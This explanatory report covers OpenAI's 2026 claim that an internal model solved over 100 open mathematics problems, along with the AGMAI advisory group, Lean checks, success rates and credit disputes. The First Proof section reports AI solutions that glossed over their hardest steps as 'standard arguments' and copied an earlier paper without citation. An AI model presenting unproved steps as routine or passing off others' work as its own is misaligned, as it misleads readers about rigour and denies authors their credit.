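# OpenAI's September 2026 announcement of more than 100 solved mathematical problems, and the advisory group at the Institute for Advanced Study

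## What did AI and mathematics look like before September 2026?

On 21 September 2026, the AI company OpenAI published a post titled *Advisory Group on Mathematics and Artificial Intelligence*, announcing that an unreleased internal model, in training since 28 August, had resolved more than 100 long-standing open problems in mathematics. The same day, nine mathematicians introduced the advisory group (AGMAI), an independent body at the Institute for Advanced Study, a centre for theoretical research in Princeton, New Jersey. Its first task was to advise OpenAI on how to release the results. OpenAI published 722 manuscripts on 6 October, and mathematicians have been checking and arguing about them since.

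### Problems, conjectures and proofs

An open problem is a precisely stated mathematical question with no published answer. In 1946, the Hungarian mathematician Paul Erdős asked how many pairs among n points on a flat sheet can lie exactly one unit apart. The problem stayed open until May 2026.

A conjecture is a statement that mathematicians suspect is true but have not proved. For example, n² + n + 41 is a prime number for every whole number n from 0 to 39, so someone might conjecture that it is always prime. That conjecture is false, because n = 40 gives 1,681, which is 41 × 41. A single case that breaks the pattern, called a counterexample, is enough to refute a conjecture, no matter how many other cases fit it.

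A proof is an argument that covers every case at once. For example, any two odd numbers can be written as 2a + 1 and 2b + 1, where a and b are whole numbers. Their sum is 2(a + b + 1), which is twice a whole number, so two odd numbers always add up to an even one. Research proofs must also cover every case, but they are much longer and rely on earlier theorems that the reader has to trust or look up.

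The Millennium Prize Problems are seven questions for which the Clay Mathematics Institute offered $1 million each in May 2000. OpenAI's internal model had resolved one of them, about the Navier–Stokes equations of fluid flow, earlier in September. The Fields Medal, the most prestigious prize in mathematics, goes every four years to mathematicians of about 40 or younger.

### How mathematicians publish

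A mathematician with a new proof usually posts a preprint, a manuscript that anyone can read before a journal has vetted it. The author also submits the paper to a journal for peer review. The editor sends it to referees, experts in the same area who check the argument and may ask for repairs. For a long paper, they can take a year or more. In the meantime, the author gives talks and answers colleagues' questions. AGMAI's *Responsible Release of AI-Generated Mathematics* (2026) states the norm underlying this process, that authors should understand their own argument, have verified it themselves and take full responsibility for it.

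Priority, the credit for being first, matters a great deal in mathematics, where nobody can patent a theorem. The date on the preprint usually decides who gets it. Papers also credit individual ideas by citing where each borrowed one first appeared, and an author who has the same idea independently must still cite whoever published it earlier. AGMAI holds AI companies to the same custom, even when a model produced the idea without help.

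### Lean and formalization

Referees are slow and sometimes miss errors. Formalization is a different kind of check. *What mathematicians should know about the Lean Theorem Prover* (Hales, 2026) defines a formal proof as one that has been checked exhaustively, down to the foundations of mathematics and the basic rules of logic. This takes so many steps that a computer has to do it. Lean is a programming language for writing formal proofs, and the most popular such language among mathematicians, according to *Lean for the working mathematician* (Taylor, 2026). Its users share a library, Mathlib, with over a million lines of definitions and theorems that Lean has already checked.

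Euclid's theorem that the primes never run out makes a good example. On the website of Lean the statement reads:

```
theorem exists_infinite_primes (n : ℕ) :
  ∃ p, n ≤ p ∧ Prime p
```

In words, for any natural number n, there is a prime p greater than or equal to n. Since n can be arbitrarily large, there are infinitely many primes.

The proof starts from n! + 1, where n! is the product of the whole numbers from 1 to n. Let p be the smallest factor of n! + 1 above 1. Then p is prime, because any factor of p between 1 and p would be a smaller factor of n! + 1. If p were less than n, it would be one of the numbers multiplied to make n!, so it would divide both n! and n! + 1, and therefore their difference, 1. No prime divides 1, so p is at least n.

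An author working in Lean enters these steps one at a time, and after each one the screen shows the goal, which is what remains to be proved. Every step must follow from the definitions, an earlier line or a theorem in the library. Lean breaks the steps into elementary inferences, and a small core program, the kernel, checks each of them. If the author left out the argument that p is at least n, that goal would stay open and the file would fail to compile. The author could get around this with the keyword "sorry", a placeholder that closes any goal without proving it. *The Math Is Haunted* (Abramov, 2025) demonstrates this on the theorem that 2 = 2. A formalization is complete only when it contains no "sorry".

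The kernel cannot check whether the code matches the question a mathematician had in mind. If "n ≤ p ∧" were deleted from the statement above, it would assert only that a prime exists. The number 2 proves that, and Lean would still accept the file under the name exists_infinite_primes. Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a post on the mathematician Kevin Buzzard's blog, contains a less obvious example. It concerns Fermat's Last Theorem, which says that no positive whole numbers satisfy aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ when n is 3 or more. A two-line Lean version looks right, but it is false because Lean counts 0 as a natural number, and a = b = c = 0 satisfies the equation. That mistake would soon be found, since nobody can prove a false statement, but a mistake that makes a statement easier to prove can go unnoticed.

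So a person has to read the formal statement and confirm that it matches the original problem. An expert can check two lines of code in a moment. Checking is much harder when the library lacks the concepts that the problem uses. In November 2026, a formal statement of the Hodge conjecture, another of the Millennium problems, relied on more than 10,000 lines of code on top of Mathlib.

By the end of the summer, AI systems had become very good at producing this kind of code. On 4 September Anthropic, a rival of OpenAI, announced a complete Lean proof of Fermat's Last Theorem. The theorem was the last item on a list of 100 formalization challenges that had served as a benchmark for 20 years. Buzzard, who had been formalizing a different proof of it, conceded defeat in Xena's *FLT* (2026). The code ran to 13 million lines. Buzzard's computer ran out of memory compiling it, and Anthropic had to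 lend him a machine with 96 cores.

### February: First Proof

Most tests of AI in mathematics had used contest questions, which are a weak measure of research ability. In *First Proof* (Abouzaid, Blumberg and colleagues, 2026), eleven mathematicians instead set ten questions that had come up in their own work. They had solved each one in roughly five pages or less and had kept the answers off the internet, so that a system could not find them by searching the literature. They then posted the answers online in encrypted form, for release on 13 February. Most of the questions were lemmas, intermediate steps in larger papers. The organizers stressed that they were testing only the last and best-defined stage of research, after somebody has chosen the question and invented the concepts for it.

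OpenAI ran an internal model on all ten problems. In *Our First Proof submissions* (2026), dated 20 February, the company said that at least five of the proofs (problems 4, 5, 6, 9 and 10) had a high chance of being correct. It had at first believed its answer to problem 2 as well, but withdrew that claim after the organizers and others examined it. Staff sometimes suggested that the model retry a promising strategy, asked it for fuller versions of some proofs after experts commented, and for some problems picked the best of a few attempts. OpenAI acknowledged that this was not a properly controlled evaluation. Scientific American's *As AI keeps improving, mathematicians struggle to foretell their own future* reports an outside tally of five problems solved by OpenAI, about six by Google DeepMind, and up to eight solved at least partially by AI overall.

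### May: the unit-distance conjecture

On 20 May, OpenAI (2026) announced that an internal model had disproved Erdős's conjecture about points one unit apart. This result was much more significant than the previous ones because the problem was famous and nobody had already solved it.

The function u(n) gives the largest possible number of such pairs among n points. Points spaced along a line give n − 1 pairs, and a square grid gives about 2n. Erdős rescaled the grid to get n^(1 + C/log log n) pairs, for some constant C. The extra term in the exponent shrinks towards zero as n grows, so the count rises only slightly faster than n. Erdős conjectured that this was essentially the best possible, meaning that u(n) is at most n^(1 + o(1)), where o(1) stands for a term that tends to zero. The best proven upper bound, from 1984, is much higher, proportional to n^(4/3). The model's construction gives,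 for infinitely many values of n, a set of n points with at least n^(1 + δ) pairs, where δ is a fixed number above zero. This disproves the conjecture, because n^(1 + δ) eventually exceeds n^(1 + o(1)) however small δ is.

After checking the proof, nine mathematicians wrote a simplified version in *Remarks on the disproof of the unit distance conjecture* (Alon, Bloom and colleagues, 2026). Erdős's grid is made of Gaussian integers, numbers of the form a + bi where i is the square root of −1. The new construction uses larger number systems, called algebraic number fields, in which each number has many complex coordinates at once, so that the numbers form a lattice in a space of many dimensions. Each field contains a large set of numbers whose coordinates all have absolute value 1. Adding one of these to a lattice point moves it by exactly 1 in every coordinate. The construction takes all the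 lattice points inside a big box and keeps only one coordinate of each, which gives a set of points in the plane. A typical point then has a partner at distance 1 for nearly every number in the large set. As the fields grow, that set grows fast enough to raise the exponent by a fixed amount.

Golod and Shafarevich had already shown that suitable fields exist. Alon and colleagues trace other crucial ideas to Ellenberg and Venkatesh and to Hajir, Maire and Ramakrishna. The new steps were to let the fields grow without limit and to apply these ideas to a question about points in the plane. Alon and colleagues gave an explicit value for δ of about 6 × 10⁻³⁸, which Will Sawin, one of the nine, soon raised to 0.014.

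Timothy Gowers, a Fields medallist and another of the nine, called the result "a milestone in AI mathematics". Quanta Magazine described it as the first historically significant proof to come from an AI model, and noted that people used related techniques to solve other important problems within days. But several of the experts OpenAI had consulted told Scientific American, for *OpenAI announces AI's biggest math breakthrough yet*, that a proof of the conjecture would have been far richer than a counterexample, because a proof usually demands new insights that carry over to other problems. The paper broke with custom by naming OpenAI as its author and listing no human co-authors, as the blog Computational Complexity (2026) pointed out.

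A Lean version followed in June. *Beyond the Library* (2026) describes a 14,831-line formalization that takes two older theorems as given, so the computer checked everything except those two. Many formalizations of recent research also take earlier results as given, and a reader has to know which ones.

### June: a stricter First Proof

All of OpenAI's results so far came from models that outsiders could not use, under conditions that OpenAI chose. The First Proof organizers therefore ran the tests themselves in their second round, using only public models and allowing no human help once a run had started. *First Proof Second Batch* (Abouzaid, Srivastava and colleagues, 2026) describes how they tested four systems on ten new problems and recruited 30 referees to grade the 39 solutions without knowing which system had written which. For seven of the ten problems, at least one solution received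 a passing grade, meaning that it was essentially flawless or needed only minor revision. On one problem, in metric geometry, no system made substantial progress.

The referees complained that the systems tended to work out routine steps in great detail and rush through the hardest one, sometimes with a remark that it followed from "standard arguments". The systems also cited sources poorly. Several solutions to one problem followed an earlier paper by the problem's author almost line by line, including its terminology and labels, without mentioning it. The organizers wrote that a human who submitted such a solution would have been accused of plagiarism.

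### August: ten advances

On 1 August OpenAI released ten results from an internal version of Astra, its next major model. OpenAI's *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science* covers problems from many fields. One result improves the known limits on how densely balls can fill a space of very many dimensions. Another shows that there is a group (a set with a rule for combining its elements) that simpler groups cannot approximate in a particular way. The others include a result about the computational hardness of lattice problems, which is relevant to post-quantum cryptography, and solutions to three problems of Erdős. People prepared the manuscripts with the model's help, and the model then formalized each argument in Lean. The manuscript ran to 249 pages, Quartz (2026) reported, and the Lean code contained no "sorry", the keyword that marks a missing proof.

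The price drew almost as much attention as the mathematics. OpenAI said the tokens needed to find the solutions (the chunks of text by which companies bill for a model's work) cost roughly $2,000 in total. The programmer Simon Willison (2026) read the figure as under $2,000 for each problem. Either amount is tiny, and neither includes the failed attempts. Willison noticed at once that OpenAI had not said how many problems it had given the model. Ten successes out of twelve would mean something very different from ten out of a thousand. Noam Brown of OpenAI said that the company had tried other major problems without success and had not spent much on any of them, but he gave no number. The newsletter thezvi reprinted his comment in *OpenAI's Unreleased Model Astra Solves Ten Major Open Mathematics Problems*.

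According to the same newsletter, within a day Levent Alpöge had solved five of the ten problems with Claude Fable, an Anthropic model, using a generic prompt and no internet access. Alpöge knew that an AI could solve these problems, which OpenAI had not known beforehand. Even so, part of Astra's success probably came from somebody deciding to give the problems to an AI.

The most contentious issue was credit. The sphere-packing proof depends on an argument that Stephen Miller of Yeshiva University and a collaborator had published in 2016, and according to Scientific American's *OpenAI's latest math breakthroughs commit research misconduct, experts say*, OpenAI's paper presented that argument as its own. Miller spoke of research misconduct. The key step in the result on groups combined ideas from papers published in 2016 and 2019. Francesco Fournier-Facio, a group theorist at Cambridge, thought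 that OpenAI's mathematicians had done their best to attribute those ideas in the paper. He blamed the publicity, which had said that there had been no progress on the main result of the problems for at least a decade. OpenAI changed its wording and promised small updates to the paper. These disputes did not affect the correctness of the proofs, and a Lean check could not have caught the attribution problems because Lean's kernel checks only whether a proof is valid.

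Anthropic was also using AI for mathematics by this point. An unreleased version of its Claude model had improved a decades-old bound related to the Riemann hypothesis, a Millennium problem that dates from 1859. Axios' *AI is changing math* (2026) reported on 8 September that the model worked for a day and a half and coordinated about 60 subagents, copies of itself that each take on part of a task. That week, OpenAI released Astra to the public as GPT-6 Astra. The company had already begun training the internal model behind the September announcement.

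## What did OpenAI announce on 21 September 2026?

OpenAI made its main claims in the first three sentences of the post. It said it had begun training a new internal model on 28 August and that, in addition to the Navier–Stokes problem, the model had "resolved more than 100 long-standing open problems across most areas of mathematics". It said the speed had surprised even its own mathematicians. OpenAI did not publish the proofs until 6 October, so for 15 days other mathematicians had little besides this wording with which to assess the claims.

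### The wording

The model's training began on 28 August, 24 days before the announcement, though some reports rounded this up to about a month. According to OpenAI's account, quoted by Willison (2026) in *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem*, agents (running copies of the model) reached their solution to that problem on 5 September, about 88 hours after the first of them started. The model was therefore working on a Millennium problem within five days of the start of its training. The other solutions average more than four a day over the 24 days.

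OpenAI announced more than 100 solved problems, but the results it later published covered 372. The model may have solved many more in the meantime, or OpenAI may have counted more strictly in September. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson (2026) links to one of the published manuscripts, a proof of the Unique Games Conjecture, which is a central conjecture about how hard it is to find approximate solutions to optimization problems. The file name includes the date 23 September, two days after the announcement. This suggests the proof was a late addition, though the model could also have finished writing up an existing proof that day. Readers can't tell from the September post which of the 372 problems were in the original count.

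"Long-standing" is vaguer than OpenAI's earlier wording. OpenAI had at first said that the problems behind its ten results of 1 August had gone at least a decade without progress, a claim Fournier-Facio objected to. "Long-standing" specifies neither a minimum age nor a period without progress, so it is much harder to dispute. Age is also a poor guide to difficulty, since some problems are old only because hardly anyone has tried them.

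OpenAI did not explain how it divided mathematics into areas. The Mathematics Subject Classification, which journals and databases use to sort papers, has 63 top-level headings, so by that scheme "most" would mean at least 32. *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) roughly supports the claim, describing the October release as covering most broad areas of the subject. This breadth made the announcement more impressive, since a model that had found one powerful trick would probably have succeeded mainly in a few fields. It also gave mathematicians in almost any field reason to wonder about their own problems.

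The remark about surprise is hard to assess because OpenAI neither named the mathematicians nor said what they had expected. It linked the words "pace of its progress" to its post of 8 September, *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026), which had already described a "step change" in the model's performance. The surprise explains why OpenAI made an announcement before the results were ready. OpenAI said it had led to discussions inside the company about how best to inform mathematicians, "to prepare and adapt the field".

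OpenAI also made the general point that discoveries in mathematics may have a wide range of applications, though the published results have not yet given this much support. In *The Mathocalypse*, Aaronson (2026) wrote on 9 October that he knew of no direct practical implications of any of the results, but expected some to follow once mathematicians understood the new ideas.

### What OpenAI left out

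OpenAI did not list the problems, publish the proofs or say how many problems the model had tried. In its own announcement that day, AGMAI did not vouch for the results, describing them as results "that they [OpenAI] report have been produced by their internal model".

OpenAI also did not define "resolved" in the post. The word normally covers both proofs and disproofs, such as OpenAI's disproof of the unit-distance conjecture in May. Whether it covers partial results is less clear. If a model proved a conjecture about all whole numbers only for the even ones, the result could be publishable, but most mathematicians would still call the problem open. This distinction mattered in October. By Leech and colleagues' count, OpenAI claimed full solutions to 63% of the 372 problems and solutions to special cases of another 27%. "Resolved" also did not necessarily mean that a computer had checked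 the proof, since only 42% came with a complete Lean proof.

The announcement did not say how many problems the model had attempted. Willison had complained about the same omission in August, when OpenAI released its ten results. TechSpot's *OpenAI publishes 722 AI-generated math papers as researchers challenge its closed model* (2026) reports that OpenAI eventually gave a figure of about 4,000 problems. The model produced results on 372 of them, or about 9%. Roughly 234 were full solutions, or about 6% of the problems attempted.

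Leech and colleagues still call this "insanely impressive", but they point out that an earlier OpenAI announcement had given a rate of 45%. The two figures need not conflict, because the rate depends heavily on which problems are included. A hundred solutions would come from about 220 problems at a rate of 45%, or about 1,100 at 9%. Someone reading the September post on the 21st could not have told which was the case, though the two rates suggest very different chances of the model solving the next problem it was given.

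### From the announcement to the release

| Date (2026) | Event |
|---|---|
| 28 August | OpenAI began training the internal model. |
| 1 September | OpenAI heard rumours that two Millennium Prize problems had been resolved. They helped prompt it to try the model on all the open ones. |
| 5 September | The agents reached a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem. Writing and checking a Lean version took another 17 hours. |
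| 8 September | OpenAI published that solution. It released GPT-6 Astra, a different model, the same week. |
| 11 September | Twenty-five Fields medallists published a declaration criticizing the use of famous open problems as AI benchmarks. |
| 21 September | OpenAI announced the 100-plus further results, and AGMAI announced its formation. |
| 22 September | Martin Hairer, a member of AGMAI, explained his reasons for joining. |
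| 29 September | AGMAI published its recommendations on how to release AI-generated mathematics. |
| 6 October | OpenAI published 722 manuscripts on 372 problems. |

AGMAI spent the first eight of the 15 days working out its advice. On 21 September it put a feedback form online and asked mathematicians to respond as soon as possible. Melanie Matchett Wood, a Harvard number theorist and member of the group, told Harvard's student newspaper the same day that responses were already coming in. She said it was too early to say what the new norms should be and that she expected "some hard answers" (The Harvard Crimson, *Harvard Math Professor Joins Independent Group Advising AI Companies on Research Standards*, 2026).

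OpenAI released the results a week after the recommendations came out. In the accompanying post, *Sharing AI progress in mathematics*, the company said it had drawn on the group's advice.

OpenAI said in the September post that AGMAI would not advise it on how to pace its internal progress in mathematics, according to *OpenAI створює консультативну групу з математики* (Сизов, 2026), a report on the Ukrainian site InternetUA. OpenAI could therefore continue its research and accumulate more unpublished results while the group discussed how to release them.

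### Waiting without a list

Much of the early public discussion was about AGMAI rather than the problems. The software developer Manton Reece (2026) thought OpenAI had rushed out the Navier–Stokes result and called the new post "a good reset". Hairer (2026), in *Why I agreed to join AGMAI*, complained of "a torrent of misinformation" about the group and spent much of his post defending its independence. On the release, he wrote that the members had not fully decided on the best way forward. He also warned that the situation could affect the lives of very many people, so any advice would upset a sizable part of the community. In a footnote, he said he had deliberately avoided the word "career" because mathematics is much more than that to many mathematicians.

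On 15 September, six days before the announcement, Aaronson (2026) wrote in *The Age of Wonders and Terrors* that he no longer had any clue what to say when his graduate students asked what careers might await them. His 13-year-old daughter had joked that if she wanted to become a mathematician, she had maybe two more weeks. The announcement cannot have made conversations with students easier, since a student with a well-known thesis problem now knew that an AI had solved more than a hundred such problems but could not find out whether theirs was one of them. Experts expected graduate students to suffer most from the upheaval, according to The Straits Times' *‘Breathtaking’, ‘devastating’* (2026), a New York Times report from the days after the release.

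Established researchers were in the same position. Dana Moshkovitz, a complexity theorist who is married to Aaronson, had worked towards a proof of the Unique Games Conjecture for as long as he had known her. The problem was among the 372. The night the results came out, their nine-year-old son told her that a robot had solved the problem she had worked on her whole career.

### The case for and against a bare list

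OpenAI could have published the names of the problems on 21 September and the proofs later. Then only the people working on those problems would have had to worry, and a student about to write a research proposal around one of them could have chosen a different problem. The list would also have put OpenAI's claim on record, so everyone would have seen if the company later dropped a problem because the proof failed.

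But a list of the problems' names would have left out things people needed to know. For example, Roman Sauer and Sabine Braun had written a paper using a trick that replaces one kind of geometric object with another, and Hannah Alpert later extended the work. Sauer wrote in Proofs and Prompts' *100+ reactions to 100+ solutions* (2026) that the trick and both papers appear in OpenAI's solutions to two very different problems. He was astonished to find the trick in either solution, so he probably would not have guessed from the problems' names that his work had been used.

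A list without the manuscripts could also have misled people, because some of the proofs were wrong. OpenAI withdrew three soon after the release, and 14 others needed repairs, according to Leech and colleagues, who consider this normal for research at the frontier. Experts can look for such errors in the manuscripts, but a student who saw only a list might have abandoned a problem that was still open.

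The most serious objection is that a list would have started a race. Knowing that a problem has been solved is a valuable hint, even without knowing how, as Alpöge's quick solutions to five of the August problems suggest. OpenAI itself began working on Navier–Stokes after hearing rumours that somebody had resolved two Millennium problems. With a list of a hundred solved problems, anyone with access to a strong model would have known which problems to try. This would probably have led to many hasty papers and arguments over priority. People who had worked on those problems for years without such a model would have had little chance of keeping up.

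OpenAI could also have compromised by posting its list in encrypted form, as the First Proof organizers had done with their answers, and releasing the key later. This would have committed OpenAI to the original hundred without giving anyone a hint, but it would not have helped the students.

On balance, it was reasonable for OpenAI to withhold the names of the problems for 15 days, a short delay compared with the years that people spend on them. That does not justify its other omissions, because OpenAI could have published the number of attempts and defined "resolved" on 21 September without revealing any of the problems.

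## What is known about the model?

OpenAI has described the internal model's results in detail but has disclosed little about the model itself. In posts on X on 8 September, OpenAI (2026) called it a next-generation model and reported a "step-function improvement on many benchmarks", meaning a sudden jump. Most of the other known facts come from OpenAI's longer post about the Navier–Stokes problem, published the same day.

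### What OpenAI has disclosed

OpenAI began training the model on 28 August and was still training it on 8 September. It described the model as "significantly more capable than GPT‑6 Astra". During the Navier–Stokes run, OpenAI switched its agents to a further-trained version. Even later versions may have produced some of the October results, since Leech and colleagues link to one major manuscript dated 30 September. The agents could run code and read a stored copy of the internet. OpenAI said it kept them isolated and monitored them throughout.

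Neither this post nor the one that accompanied the October release gives the model's size, its training data, the training method or the amount of computing power. OpenAI also doesn't say in either post whether it started from scratch or from an earlier model.

The starting point affects how remarkable the date of 28 August is. Companies usually build a language model in two stages. In the first, pretraining, the model learns to predict the next token in an enormous collection of text. The second stage relies heavily on reinforcement learning: the model attempts tasks such as writing code or solving mathematical problems, and training reinforces whatever led to good answers. *gw's Shortform* (gw, 2026), a series of comments on the forum LessWrong, gives three to four months as the usual outside estimate for the length of a very large training run.

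28 August was most likely the start of the second stage of training, because the internal model was working on Millennium problems within five days. OpenAI had probably pretrained the underlying model before then. If so, the 24 days between 28 August and the September announcement do not include months of earlier work. OpenAI's posts neither confirm this nor rule it out.

### Testing a model during training

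Developers can use a model before its training ends. Training adjusts the model's parameters, the numbers that determine its output, in many small steps. Along the way, developers save copies of the model, called checkpoints. They can load a checkpoint onto other computers and question it like a finished model while the original continues training.

Researchers also use checkpoints to study how abilities develop. In *Training Trajectories of Language Models Across Scales*, Xia, Artetxe and colleagues tested saved checkpoints from a family of models with 125 million to 175 billion parameters. The tests covered predicting the next token, writing longer passages and practical tasks.

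When it published its ten results on 1 August, OpenAI said that it evaluates models on open research problems during development, and that one such evaluation had produced the May disproof of the unit-distance conjecture. This practice lets the company learn early what a model can do, but it also means that "the internal model" refers to a series of checkpoints, each slightly different from the last. If one checkpoint solves a problem that an earlier one failed on, the reason could be the extra training or luck, and nobody outside OpenAI can rerun either checkpoint to find out.

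### How much better was it than GPT-6 Astra?

Ordinary benchmarks could hardly have answered this question, because Astra's scores were already close to the maximum. *GPT-6 Astra*, OpenAI's announcement of the model, reported a score of 98% on FrontierMath Tier 4, the hardest level of a set of problems that mathematicians wrote to test AI. Astra also scored 99.9% on ARC-AGI-3, a test of interactive puzzles.

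Open problems don't run out in the same way, and a model can't have memorized answers that nobody has published, so OpenAI used them to compare the two models. In OpenAI's September announcement, the link to the Navier–Stokes post leads to a specific section, whose label mentions open maths problems, Astra and the internal model. OpenAI seems to have added this section after publishing the post, since the 9 September version contains no such comparison.

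The 45% success rate that Leech and colleagues contrast with the October one may well come from this comparison. They cite a post on X by Elliot Glazer, a mathematician who helped create FrontierMath, so the figure is second-hand. In their summary, they do not say which problems it covers, how many there were or whether partial solutions counted. The most natural reading is that the internal model solved 45% of a set of open problems that OpenAI had picked for testing, but that is a guess. The figure is too poorly documented to use as a general success rate.

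Besides the choice of problems, the number of attempts could help explain the drop to about 9% in October. If a model has a 10% chance of solving a problem on each attempt, its chance of solving it at least once in five independent attempts is 1 − 0.9⁵, or about 41%. Real attempts are not independent, because a model tends to get stuck in the same place, so the actual gain would be smaller. Still, a test that allowed several attempts or used groups of agents could give a much higher rate than a test with one attempt by one agent, even with the same model and problems.

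### Ten thousand agents, or one

For the Navier–Stokes problem, OpenAI ran the model as groups of agents, and agents in the same group could send each other messages. The group that found the solution had about 10,000 agents working at once. A group like this can try many approaches in parallel and build on partial results. While the agents worked, staff moved some of them from one problem to another and passed useful ideas between groups.

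The October results needed far less. Most came from a single prompt to a single agent, according to OpenAI's account in Dent's *OpenAI just posted hundreds more results on major math problems* (2026). Slashdot's *OpenAI Unleashes Hundreds More Math Results Upon a Field Already In Shock* (2026) gives the share as "almost all". OpenAI said the average result took as much computing as roughly three hours of ChatGPT Pro thinking. ChatGPT Pro is a paid version of the chatbot that can spend a long time working on a hard question. The figure measures computing power, so the agent's actual running time may have been longer or shorter.

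Leech and colleagues estimate, very roughly, that this comes to between 1 and 20 million tokens per result and costs $100 to $1,000. The agents wrote about 130 billion tokens while solving the Navier–Stokes problem, which by this estimate is at least 6,500 times as many as for an average October result. Even at 20 million tokens each, all 372 results would have taken about 7.4 billion tokens, less than 6% of the Navier–Stokes total. If the model used that many on each of the roughly 4,000 problems it tried, including those it failed to solve, the total would be 80 billion.

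The 10,000 agents wrote 130 billion tokens, an average of 13 million each. That is within the estimated range for one October result, so each agent in the group wrote about as much as an agent working alone might have. The group's advantage came from the number of agents, their messages to each other and the help from staff.

The single-agent results are better evidence of what the model itself can do, since no staff member redirected it halfway through. They also matter more in practice, because many mathematicians could pay a few hundred dollars to have a model try their problem, while few people could afford to run 10,000 agents for days.

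One of the most important results, on the zeros of the Riemann zeta function, did not come from OpenAI's standard procedure, and Leech and colleagues suspect that it took much more computing than average. OpenAI published its prompts and summaries of the model's reasoning for only ten of the results. For the other 362, outsiders can't tell whether the prompt also included a hint about how to solve the problem.

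### The evidence from pretraining loss

In November OpenAI released data on its pretraining that may help explain where the model's abilities came from. In *Perplexity and Intelligence*, OpenAI's chief scientist Pachocki (2026) argued that AI's intelligence comes mainly from training a model to predict a very large body of data, and that most other techniques only harness that intelligence. To support this, he published the company's record of log-perplexity, or pretraining loss, which measures how badly a model predicts text before the second stage of training.

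*Pre-training is (still) not plateauing* (Raschka, 2026) explains how log-perplexity is calculated, using the sentence "I really like chocolate". The model is given the first three words and assigns a probability to "chocolate" as the next token. The loss for that token is the negative natural logarithm of the probability, so it would be 0.69 at a probability of 50% and 1.39 at 25%. Log-perplexity is the average loss over all the tokens in a test text, and a lower figure is better. OpenAI used a fixed sample of its own code as the test text and kept it out of the training data.

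overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026) lists the main figures from Pachocki's post. The last column below converts each of them back into a typical probability for the correct token (strictly, the geometric mean).

| Model or range | Log-perplexity | Typical probability of the correct token |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | about 0.99 | 37% |
| GPT-4 | about 0.91 | 40% |
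| Model that "started producing groundbreaking results in mathematics" | about 0.76 | 47% |
| Range where OpenAI expects further transformative abilities | about 0.68–0.70 | 50–51% |

OpenAI needed more than three years to get from GPT-4 to the model at 0.76, although the differences in loss look small. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra and Denain, 2026), written for METR, an organization that evaluates AI models, fits two straight lines to the record. The loss fell by about 0.022 a year up to early 2026 and by about 0.156 a year from February 2026, 7.1 times as fast. Going from GPT-4's loss to 0.76 would take almost seven years at the old rate and less than one at the new rate.

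OpenAI's chart also includes an unnamed internal model, which Cotra and Denain plotted but left out of their calculation, so the acceleration doesn't depend on that model. The acceleration also began about six months before 28 August. The model behind the mathematics therefore looks more like a product of improvements already under way at OpenAI than an isolated breakthrough.

People disagree about what caused those improvements. gw thinks OpenAI had failed to scale up its pretraining for two years and then applied two years of research all at once, with plenty of computing power to spare. If so, part of the jump was catching up, and OpenAI could not repeat it at will. Pachocki is more optimistic. According to overfeed.news, he thinks pretraining could conceivably see an avalanche of fundamental advances, like the recent one in mathematics, as soon as 2027.

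The record also has weaknesses as a measurement. *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (Mowshowitz, 2026) notes that OpenAI acknowledges the test sample is small. The philosopher Toby Ord worries that the shape of the curve is an artifact of the measurement, but Mowshowitz doubts this. OpenAI also changed its tokenizer, the program that splits text into tokens, between GPT-4 and GPT-4o. Longer tokens are harder to predict, so without a correction the change could make earlier progress look smaller than it was and the recent acceleration look sharper.

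A more basic difficulty is that pretraining loss does not reflect the second stage of training. Kaplan (2026) makes this point in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, which also publishes the equivalent curve for Anthropic, where he is chief science officer. He writes that models learn to solve science problems and write code during the second stage. In OpenAI's own data, as Mowshowitz points out, GPT-4 and GPT-5.2 have nearly the same loss, although GPT-5.2 came out almost three years later and was far more capable. Almost all of that progress came from later training and from teaching models to reason at length before answering.

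So the figure of 0.76 is not enough to explain why a model began to prove theorems. There is some reason to take loss seriously, since Xia and colleagues found that models of very different sizes had improved most on much the same tokens by the time they reached the same perplexity. But nobody had predicted which abilities would appear at which level of loss, as the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky remarked when OpenAI published the chart. Most plausibly, better pretraining gave the internal model a stronger base, and reinforcement learning turned this into mathematical skill. OpenAI has published too little to show how much each contributed.

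### Has OpenAI released it?

On 6 October OpenAI said it was "working to responsibly release the model" behind the results. In mid-November it released GPT-6.2 Astra, which might be that model or a closely related one. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* presents Astra as a model for people's hardest projects. Its headings cover professional documents, computer use, coding, cybersecurity, safety and prices, but not mathematics. That would be an odd omission if OpenAI wanted to advertise the model that had solved a Millennium problem.

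gw nevertheless guessed from the labels on OpenAI's loss chart that the Navier–Stokes solution came from GPT-6.2 Astra or from an internal model that shared its pretraining. The chart shows GPT-6.2 and the unnamed internal model as separate points, and Mowshowitz describes the latter as a further step beyond GPT-6.2. If this is the model that OpenAI began training in August, then it was still unreleased in late November. But OpenAI calls many of its unreleased models "internal", and the one on the chart could equally be a newer model, with GPT-6.2 Astra as the finished version of the August one.

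Shared pretraining fits what is known about the timing, because OpenAI could have trained one base model further for research mathematics and, separately, for office work. Outsiders could look for evidence by giving GPT-6.2 Astra OpenAI's ten published prompts. A failure would suggest that the public model is weaker, but a success would be harder to interpret because the solutions have been online since 6 October and the model may have seen them in training.

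## How was the Navier–Stokes problem solved, and who disputes the credit?

On 8 September, OpenAI published a proof that the standard equations of fluid motion can break down. In the proof, a smooth force sets a still fluid moving, and the speed of part of the fluid grows without limit within a finite time. This is the internal model's most famous result. It is also the most disputed, because two mathematicians had been using OpenAI's tools to work on closely related problems.

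### The equations

Claude-Louis Navier and George Gabriel Stokes developed the equations in the nineteenth century. Engineers use them to design aircraft, and forecasters use them to predict the weather. The equations treat a fluid as a continuous substance and ignore its molecules. Fefferman's *Existence and Smoothness of the Navier–Stokes Equation* (2022), the official description of the prize problem, gives them in a form equivalent to this:

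```
∂u/∂t + (u · ∇)u = ν∆u − ∇p + f
∇ · u = 0
```

Here u is the fluid's velocity at each point and time, and p is its pressure. The first line is Newton's second law, F = ma, for a small parcel of fluid. The parcel's acceleration is on the left and the forces on it are on the right.

- ∂u/∂t is the rate at which the velocity changes at a fixed point.
- (u · ∇)u is the extra acceleration of a parcel that moves to a place where the flow is different. River water speeds up as it enters a narrow stretch, even if the flow at every fixed point stays the same.
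- ν∆u is friction within the fluid, which evens out differences in speed between neighbouring parcels. The number ν is the viscosity, which is high for honey and low for water.
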